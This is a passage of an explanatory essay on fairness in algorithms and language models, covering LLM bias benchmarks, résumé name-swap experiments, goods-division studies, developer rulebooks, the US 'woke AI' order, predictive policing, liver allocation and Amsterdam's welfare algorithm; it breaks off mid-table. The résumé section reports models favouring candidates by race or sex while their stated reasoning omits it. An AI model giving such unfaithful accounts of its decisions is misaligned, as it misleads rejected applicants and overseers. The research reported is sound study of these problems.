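A language model instructed to be fair has to interpret the word "fair" for itself, as people do when they answer a survey question. Suppose the software company drops its experience rule, gives a chatbot its 2,000 applications and asks it to choose 900 people fairly. The company gets a list of 900 names even though nobody has specified a target variable, a cutoff or a statistical criterion.

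A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing, in which lawyers, economists and angry customers use "fair" differently. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and written principles. How the model applies the word depends on both stages of training and on the rest of the conversation. Researchers infer its conception of fairness by changing one detail of a request and seeing whether the answer changes, because it can't be looked up in the code.

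### When groups should be treated differently

Most of these tests treat any change in the answer as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They think this is the wrong standard for many questions. For example, an American shop that bans headwear can forbid a job applicant's baseball cap but may have to make an exception for a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

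They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for a distinction between groups and half do not. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are about values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful. Each model gets two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
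- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the distinctions the model draws where it should draw none.

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and also picks a group in 200 questions that don't. It scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always drew a distinction could score 1 on the first measure, but no more than 0.5 on the second.

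In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests, where random guessing would score 0.33. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where there were none.

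The factual questions give the stronger evidence, because a false answer about who works in an occupation is fair to nobody. The right answers to the questions about values depend on which values one accepts. One set is about whether more effort should go into recruiting members of either of two groups into an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would always answer "neither" and score zero for difference awareness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject some of these values, and advise against averaging the eight sets.

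### The same résumé under another name

Employers who use a language model to screen job applicants usually want it to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models do this. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names, to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias.

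With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked, and interview rates differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's details, the gap for Mistral's Small 24B model rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

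When the models treated candidates differently by race or gender, they favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Human employers in the well-known résumé experiment had favoured white-sounding names. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page, but removing those phrases made little difference. Developers may have overcorrected when they tried to train out prejudice, though the experiments don't test this.

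An 11-point gap can matter legally. If a model interviewed 50% of black candidates and 39% of white ones, the ratio would be 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. A rejected white applicant could also complain of direct discrimination, since the same résumé under another name would have got an interview. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey disagreed about algorithms that deliberately favour marginalised groups, but here the employer had told the model not to favour anyone.

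Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The explanations from the other models the researchers checked didn't mention them either. Colorado's new law gives rejected applicants an explanation of the software's role. If an employer passed on only the model's stated reasons, the applicant might get a plausible explanation that left out what had changed the decision.

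Karvonen and Marks had more success when they altered the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about white people and for text about black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, associated with race. They then changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

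where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3, and a résumé at 3.8 moves to 3. The researchers did the same for gender. They found these directions using a separate set of invented cases, but the method still reduced the gaps on real résumés to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically black college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

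An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access, which excludes most commercial chatbots. The edit might also make a model worse at questions like the one about the hijab, where the right answer depends on a person's group. And it equalises treatment only for people with the same résumé. An edited chatbot could still select 60% of the software company's male applicants for interview and 30% of its female applicants if it gave as much weight to five years' experience as the company did.

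### Dividing goods

Many questions of fairness are about how to share things out. Economists have defined several standards for this, which can conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods and two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to each | Standard met |
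|---|---|---|---|
| First good | Second good | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness: neither prefers the other's share |
| Third good | First good | 35 and 35 | Equality |
| First good | Second and third | 45 and 65 | Maximin: the worse-off person does as well as possible |
| First and third | Second good | 80 and 40 | Highest total value |

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, problems about dividing goods that people had answered in a 2007 study, and asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem. People often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that no one preferred someone else's share to their own. When some of the goods were money, people often used it to reduce inequality. Among the models, only GPT-4o did.

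But when the researchers offered a menu of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. Recognising an equal division is easier than finding one, so the models' own proposals may reflect their arithmetic more than their idea of fairness. Testing these models only with menus would have greatly overstated how often they produced equal divisions themselves.

Later models still differ from people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people who had each answered ten questions about pirates sharing treasure. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you, and your share is a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This is more than a proportional share, which would be $59 among four pirates, but you might still envy a pirate whose share you would value at $80.

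People and models broadly agreed about which standards were fairer, but most models were stricter. The study compared answers about shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards. When shown only their own share, people accepted it 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33% of the time. When everyone's share was visible, the figures were 86% and 19%. Across all questions, GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

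In another version, participants could swap shares with another pirate. When a swap would benefit both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it over 80% of the time. A substantial minority of people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Because a model has no use for a trophy, these results are evidence of how it plays a self-interested pirate, but little evidence of what it would advise a charity to do.

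The wording of the question also affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model saw only its own share and had to judge whether it was acceptable, it mostly checked whether the share was proportional. When it had to decide whether to swap, it usually considered only its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. The software company might therefore get a different standard if it asked "Is this shortlist fair?" rather than "Would you replace anyone on it?"

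A strict standard can also harm the people a model represents. An envy-free division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so a model that requires one might reject a deal that the person it represents would gladly have taken. Training on human answers did not solve the problem. One small model learned to give the most common answer whether or not the division was fair, and another became much less accurate on questions about swapping. The study left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are central to most disputes about equity.

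### What developers write down

Developers try to influence these interpretations with written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version aimed to make models useful and safe, but also to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". A company with that last aim has a reason to avoid answers about race or sex that would cause a scandal, even if those answers are fair.

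OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the rules around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. None of these is called fairness. The closest may be care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for social and professional norms. These are good reasons to consider a rejected applicant, but they don't settle whether she should get credit for the experience she would have gained if employers hadn't been sexist.

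The values can also conflict. The software company may want a quick shortlist of experienced people, while caring about the applicants may mean looking more closely at those with short careers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. But a passage he quotes suggests that a model should point out consequences a user may have overlooked, without substituting its own judgement. Following this approach, the chatbot could warn the company that its rule would halve women's chance of an interview, and then let the company decide.

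OpenAI's earlier rules treated fairness and political balance separately. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the February 2025 version listed "Uphold fairness" apart from the user-level rules, which users can override. "Assume an objective point of view" was a user-level rule, so a user could ask for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also uses "fair" in another sense. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI to be "fair, safe, and freely available", which seems to be about who gets to use AI and benefit from it.

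Written rules need interpretation too. In 2025, OpenAI had a model rank possible answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with those of members of the public. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high for the principles on fairness and objectivity. OpenAI acknowledged that a rule such as fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could be read in many ways, leading to different rankings. The agreement with the public is encouraging for chatbot conversations, but people who agree on which answer is fairer may still disagree about who should get a job.

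Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. A model with good judgement may handle unforeseen cases better, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule. Neither kind of document guarantees fair behaviour. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models from both companies favoured the same groups despite direct instructions not to.

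### The "woke AI" order

The American government has also tried to influence what developers train into their models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output.

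The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. New contracts must require models to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be nonpartisan and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

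Vendors must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, the model's standing instructions and any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include a state law like the one xAI sued to block in Colorado. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own contracts in May. The memorandum sets no threshold for unacceptable political bias, and it expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

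The ban on building in partisan judgements covers only what developers do intentionally. If a model unintentionally favours black candidates by 11 points, its developer may not have broken that rule. Discrimination law based only on intent has a similar weakness, except that here the people who lose out are white. An agency that cared about the gap would have to ask for test results and check that the tests used realistic prompts.

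The order and the research by Wang and colleagues have different politics, but both count it as a failure when a model gives a false answer about race or sex to seem unbiased, as Google's Gemini did when it drew an Asian Nazi soldier. Wang and colleagues also want models to recognise that the same insult can do more harm to one group than to another, which supporters of the order may well regard as ideology.

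### Can a model be politically neutral?

OpenAI thinks a chatbot can at least aim for neutrality. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and describes an effort to make this principle measurable. Earlier that year, the company had removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. A spokesperson said this was to streamline the document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025).

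Testers can check a model for political bias with pairs of prompts, a method the procurement guidance mentions. For example, they could ask for the best case for affirmative action and the best case against it, then compare the answers. If the model writes a strong essay for one side but responds to the other request with a lecture or a refusal, it is treating users differently because of their politics. Developers can find and correct such differences, and people on both sides have reason to want this.

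Giving matching answers to equivalent prompts doesn't make a model neutral about everything, because someone has to decide which prompts are equivalent and which topics are open to debate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* expresses doubt that a model can provide "important context" while avoiding controversy. Under the rules it describes, ChatGPT would help someone start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions, but would not help forge a doctor's signature, because that is illegal. The law is a reasonable dividing line, but people who think tobacco companies do more harm than forgers will not find it neutral.

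The order has a similar problem. Its supporters can argue that ignoring race is the neutral default, since it treats everyone as an individual, and that a government may choose what software it buys. Opponents see ignoring race as taking a side, because it leaves the effects of past discrimination in place. If fairness is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, searching for the correct definition won't make a model neutral.

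A chatbot can still describe the rival definitions fairly. Asked whether the software company should count experience, it could explain formal equality of opportunity, Rawls's version and Roemer's, and give the best arguments for each. But when the company asks for 900 names, some of these conceptions will produce different lists, and the chatbot can return only one. It could ask the company which conception to use. The chatbot would then avoid taking a side, but the employer would make the choice, and the 1,100 people it rejects would have no say.

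## How algorithms change the values they apply

The chatbot's list of 900 names also affects next year's list. Some of the people it selects will get jobs and gain experience, while applicants who aren't hired will still have short careers when they next apply. An algorithm can therefore change the facts people use to judge whether a decision is fair. There is much less evidence that algorithms also change what people mean by fairness.

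### Feedback in police records

Some police forces have used software that sends officers wherever past records show the most crime. The officers record the crimes they find there, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of that colour.

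If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each one gets settles at a random level, which depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer ends up patrolling only B, although B would get 52% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime.

Calls from residents reduce the problem, because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. By the researchers' formula, B gets 54% of patrols if residents' reports have half the weight in the data, 62% if they have a tenth and 91% if they have a hundredth. The researchers also propose a correction that gives less weight to crimes officers find in places they visit often.

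Ensign and colleagues' model makes the generous assumption that officers find crime at its true rate, and it does not account for crime that patrols prevent. It builds on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied PredPol, a program then in use in Los Angeles, to drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. Neither study measured how a real police force used the software. But if this feedback loop does occur, a risk score trained on arrests could be perfectly calibrated for arrests in two areas while exaggerating the difference in crime between them.

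### When a prediction changes the outcome

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Suppose a borrower has a 10% risk of default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges riskier people more, which makes their loans harder to repay, so each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk. A lender that predicts 10% will see 15% of such borrowers default. If it retrains its model and predicts 15%, it will see 17.5%. The process settles where the prediction p satisfies

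p = 10% + 0.5p,

which gives p = 20%. The score is then calibrated, and an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the lender's own prices cause half the risk.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of this research, treats the delayed effects of fairness rules as another case of performative prediction. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied whether such rules help disadvantaged groups once loans have changed people's credit ratings. If repaying a loan changes a rating by c₊ points and defaulting changes it by c₋, the expected change for someone with a chance ρ of repaying is

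Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ).

In the lending example, suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's rating and default subtracts 100. A loan then raises a high scorer's rating by 20 points on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100) and lowers a low scorer's by 70. The table gives the average change across everyone in each group, counting the change as zero for people the lender refuses.

| Rule | Change in A | Change in B |
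|---|---|---|
| Approve all high scorers | +12 | +4 |
| Approve 20% of each group | +4 | +4 |
| Approve 40% of each group | +8 | −10 |
| Approve 60% of each group | +12 | −24 |

Suppose a regulator requires a lender to approve the same share of each group but lets the lender choose that share. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, it makes an average of $200 per loan to high scorers and loses an average of $2,200 per loan to low scorers. If the groups were the same size, the lender would approve 20% of each, which is levelling down. But if A had more than 11 times as many members as B, the profit from A's high scorers would outweigh the losses on B's low scorers, and the lender would approve 60% of each. B's average rating would then fall by 24 points, whereas without the rule it would have risen by 4.

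Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen generally when the disadvantaged group is small enough, and that requiring equal true positive rates can do similar harm. That requirement can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when the group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones, because the lender already approves nearly everyone in it who would repay.

Either fairness criterion can improve a group's ratings, lower them or leave them unchanged, so Liu and colleagues don't conclude that such criteria are generally harmful. The criteria are more likely to help if the lender has underestimated the group. If group B's low scorers really repaid 80% of the time, each extra loan would raise the borrower's rating by 20 points on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead maximise the group's improvement while limiting its own loss of profit. *Enforcing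 Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a training method for keeping delayed harm within set limits.

Both approaches need a good model of how loans affect people, and a credit rating is an incomplete measure of that. A woman who defaults on a car loan, for example, may still have kept her job because of the car. The analysis also covers only one round of lending, and according to the paper, wider economic changes will probably matter more over long periods.

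### Refused everywhere

The harm to an applicant also depends on what other lenders do. Creel and Hellman worry about lenders that all use the same model. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, about one good borrower in ten million will be refused by all ten. If they all use the same model, one in five will be.

Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing the lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference. In practice the figure would probably lie in between, since lenders with different models still use similar credit files. Lenders could deliberately use different models, but those that gave up the most accurate one would make more mistakes overall. Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday is partly similar, since he blames one company's software for rejections by many employers.

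### Actuaries and test designers

Changes in what people mean by fairness are harder to trace, and some of the history is older than machine learning. Rodrigo Ochigame recounts in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) how American civil-rights and feminist campaigners attacked insurers for treating people differently by race, neighbourhood and sex. Insurers answered with "actuarial fairness", the idea that a price is fair if it matches the customer's risk. This made a dispute about what people owe one another look like a technical question for actuaries.

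The insurers' idea became influential, but courts rejected some uses of it. Women live longer than men on average, so by this standard a woman should pay more for the same monthly pension. The Los Angeles water and power department charged its female employees more for that reason, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that Title VII forbade it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against different insurance prices for men and women.

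*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces a similar history in educational and employment testing. In the 1960s Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, which computer scientists reinvented in 2016 as equal opportunity.

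The lending model passes Cleary's test and fails the other two. The lender approves 107 applicants in group A for every 100 in that group who would repay, but only about 63 in group B. Researchers who studied testing never agreed on one criterion, and interest in the question faded by the end of the 1970s.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the COMPAS dispute led many scholars to assume that some mathematical formula must matter to fairness. It quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that treating a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan thinks the focus on disparities drew attention away from other objections. Even if COMPAS had made mistakes at the same rate for black and white defendants, one could still ask whether a court may jail people for crimes they have not committed. These accounts are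 good evidence that the dispute changed what researchers study and what companies audit, but they don't show that it changed the public's idea of fairness.

### Who gets a liver

Narayanan claims that algorithms have already changed the values used to allocate organs for transplant. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why automation might favour utilitarian ethics, which aims for the greatest total benefit. It is easier to calculate benefits than to judge whether someone deserves help, and no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking.

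Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre offered them to patients by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) then introduced a national ranking for many of these livers. A formula with 28 variables predicts how long each patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without it. The difference is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

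The official rule for allocating livers moved from need towards total benefit, but automation did not force the change. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the National Health Service (NHS) considered ranking patients by need, by expected survival after a transplant, or by the years of life a transplant would add, and chose the last. Most national schemes rank patients by need, which a computer can also calculate.

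The formula also fails to maximise benefit, because it counts only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for two and a half of those years without a transplant, and a 65-year-old for nine months. With a transplant, each would live for about four and a half of those years. The older patient gains about 3.75 years and the younger one about 2, so the older patient gets the liver, even if the younger one would gain 30 years over a lifetime and the older one 12.

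The developers limited the score's predictions to five years because they lacked longer records, although a patient group had warned them in 2015 about the effect on younger people. Over five years, predicted survival after a transplant is much the same for most groups of patients, so the score mostly measures how soon they would die without one. The NHS adopted a utilitarian aim but ended up with something close to a ranking by need. That ranking still seems to save more lives than the old system. Some young patients still receive livers. NHS Blood and Transplant says that 133 people aged 17 to 39 received one through the score over three years, and another 285 did so by other routes.

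The official aim may change again. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a 2025 statement by a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, says that a review of the scheme recommended scoring patients by need, allowing for quality of life, and providing a way to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. Officials have also changed the rules for allocating hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children will get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from December 2026, after doctors and families objected that children waited five times as long as adults.

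None of this shows that the liver formula changed anyone's moral views. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients found the bias against younger people particularly unfair, because many younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it as children. Patients were still judging the formula by ideas of responsibility that it leaves out.

### Making discrimination visible

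Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who needed a liver transplant, could check the formula for herself, which she could not have done with a doctor's private judgement. NHS staff had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the score, but she found a web app, built by a surgeon and his team, that calculated it, and she saw how heavily it counted against younger people.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to detect when an algorithm is involved. A manager who turns down a woman for a job may lie about the reason or not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the target variable and the training data, and see how it responds to altered applications. For this to work, the law has to make companies keep the relevant records and let investigators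 see them.

The repair of the hospital algorithm, which had used cost to represent medical need, supports their case. Narayanan adds that Amazon scrapped a résumé screener biased by gender, and that British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But Narayanan doubts that such changes would have happened without public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed, either. The NHS's liver score predicted longer survival for patients with cancer than for otherwise similar patients without it, so cancer patients rarely got livers. The NHS corrected this in 2022 after learning of it, but kept the five-year limit.

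Making disparities easier to measure may also affect which conception of fairness prevails. Critics can count unequal outcomes more easily in one central system than across the decisions of thousands of managers, and Narayanan thinks this helped turn algorithmic bias from a fringe idea into a near-consensus within a few years. Campaigners have found it much harder to get organisations to provide explanations and appeals, partly because these require paid staff. An organisation can then improve its fairness statistics without giving people with wrong scores anyone to complain to.

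### A new concept or a new conception?

Philosophers of technology disagree about what it would take for a machine to change a concept. A common example is the mechanical ventilator, which can keep a person's heart beating after the brain has stopped working. In the late 1960s, doctors began to declare such patients dead. This could be a change in the meaning of "death" or a new test for the same thing.

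Guido Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, suggests judging whether a concept has changed by how people reason from one concept to another. Once doctors accepted brain death, for instance, they could infer from the loss of brain function that they might stop treatment. By this standard, algorithms would have changed the concept of fairness if people began to treat "the error rates are equal" as enough to show that "the decision was fair". Companies that advertise a bias audit as proof of a fair product encourage that inference. Most scholars do not accept it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "algorithmic fairness" has no distinctive moral meaning. People who use the phrase are asking whether it is fair, in the ordinary sense, to use an algorithm in a particular way.

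Claims that algorithms change public morality are still conjectures. In experiments, people felt less outrage at algorithms than at human managers, but these experiments recorded reactions to a story on a single day. To show that algorithms had changed people's values, researchers would have to ask the same questions over many years and compare similar people whose loans, jobs or benefits did and did not depend on a score.

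## Who should decide what counts as fair

A welfare office has to choose a fairness measure, or decide to do without one, before it starts using its software, so it can't wait years to see how public opinion develops. Engineers have often made that choice themselves. Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that the choice is political and that the people it affects should have a say in it.

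Wong criticizes what he calls the technical view, on which engineers take an agreed definition of fairness and build it into an algorithm with as little loss of accuracy as possible. This works only if there is an agreed definition, and in the COMPAS dispute there wasn't one. Judges and defendants had reason to prefer different measures, and the public also cares about crimes by people the court releases, so whoever picks the measure decides whose interests come first.

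Wong appeals here to the all-affected principle, which holds that people significantly affected by a decision should take part in it, directly or through representatives. The principle is much more plausible for the high-stakes decisions Wong is concerned with than for routine ones. Taken literally, it would require public participation even when a town's engineers time the traffic lights, because the timing determines who waits longest, but few people want to take part in that decision.

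### Reasons that people can accept

Wong borrows a procedure from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who designed it for health services that can't pay for every treatment. Patients reasonably disagree about who should come first, and no moral principle is precise enough to settle the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask what kind of process would give the losers reason to accept the result. They call their answer accountability for reasonableness. Applied to algorithms, it has four conditions:

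1. Publicity: the organisation publishes its fairness measure and its reasons for choosing it.
2. Relevance: those reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all accept, would consider relevant.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge the choice, and the organisation can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Regulation: a public body makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

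Wong adds that the organisation must explain in ordinary language which groups stand to gain and lose. If it does not, its use of the algorithm is illegitimate.

Critics of the second condition complain that nobody has defined "fair-minded". Wong prefers a version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which favours the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Under this version, a lender cannot justify a refusal to an applicant by pointing to the economy's overall efficiency. Wong accepts that it does not always settle which measure to use. For example, a good borrower whom the lender refuses loses the same loan whether she belongs to group A or group B.

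In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) looks more closely at what counts as a good reason. A bank is accountable to an applicant it refuses if it owes her a justification and may face a penalty when that justification is inadequate. But somebody has to judge whether it is adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the justification only has to meet the bank's own standards, but if it has to meet the applicant's, she can reject even the most careful decision.

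Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that rules must rest on principles that all reasonable people can accept despite their religious and moral differences. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a letting agency removes that bias from its scoring software. Tenants who lose their advantage have no legitimate complaint, because their religion was never a publicly acceptable reason for favouring them. A bank that can say only that a neural network produced a score may fail to justify its decision, because it has given no principle that others could accept.

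Public reason is better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. "Innocent people of every race should face the same risk of jail" and "the same score should mean the same risk" are both principles a reasonable person could accept, but a court can't satisfy both when base rates differ by race. It would need something like Wong's procedure to choose between them.

### Elected bodies and affected people

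Josh Simons would give democratic institutions a larger role in deciding what counts as fair. In *Algorithms for the People* (2023), he argues that prediction is political because people choose how to design and use predictive tools, and that democracies should govern those choices even when private companies make them. The equality duties he proposed with Frankel are one way to govern them.

Participatory design instead involves the people a system will affect in designing it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that this matters even when it doesn't improve the results, because people who have no control over a system that shapes their lives are dominated by others. They want those people to have a voice and decision makers to take it seriously. They cite a 2019 experiment in which explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make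 participants think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Participants may have valued having a say, or they may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

A worry about all these proposals is that many people may not understand fairness measures well enough to choose between them. Experts can explain what each measure does, but this doesn't make them better judges of whose losses matter more.

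Majority prejudice is a serious problem for deciding fairness by vote. If most voters dislike welfare claimants, a vote on how to treat claimants will go badly for them. Wong rejects simple voting partly because it lets people express a preference without giving reasons or responding to other people's reasons. Wielinga and Buijsman want guaranteed representation for oppressed groups, which helps, but someone must then decide which groups qualify. A fairness measure that survives careful discussion may still be unpopular, and Narayanan warns that the public will fiercely resist a criterion it finds unacceptable, however brilliant the philosophy behind it.

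The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that participation is redundant in a country that already has elections, and that it burdens the people with the least time to spare. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a law such as the EU's AI Act leaves many important choices open, and that Dutch civil servants often develop algorithms without a decision by politicians. To address the burden, they would pay participants. Consultation can also exploit people if a company uses their knowledge to launch a product more smoothly and gives them nothing in return. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore suggest recording what participants say, so that others can check whether their input had any effect, and involving them more in governing a system than in designing it.

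### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how Amsterdam tried several of these ideas on a real system. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software meant to eventually take over the caseworkers' first check.

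The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points about each applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. It gave each application a score, and the city flagged those above 0.56.

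The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the staff to use fewer variables and to drop age, but stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate.

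Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. But anybody can weigh the group's point about proportion, which is what Binns asks of a public reason. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected, warning that correcting a bias against migrants in general could leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

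The city also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
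| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

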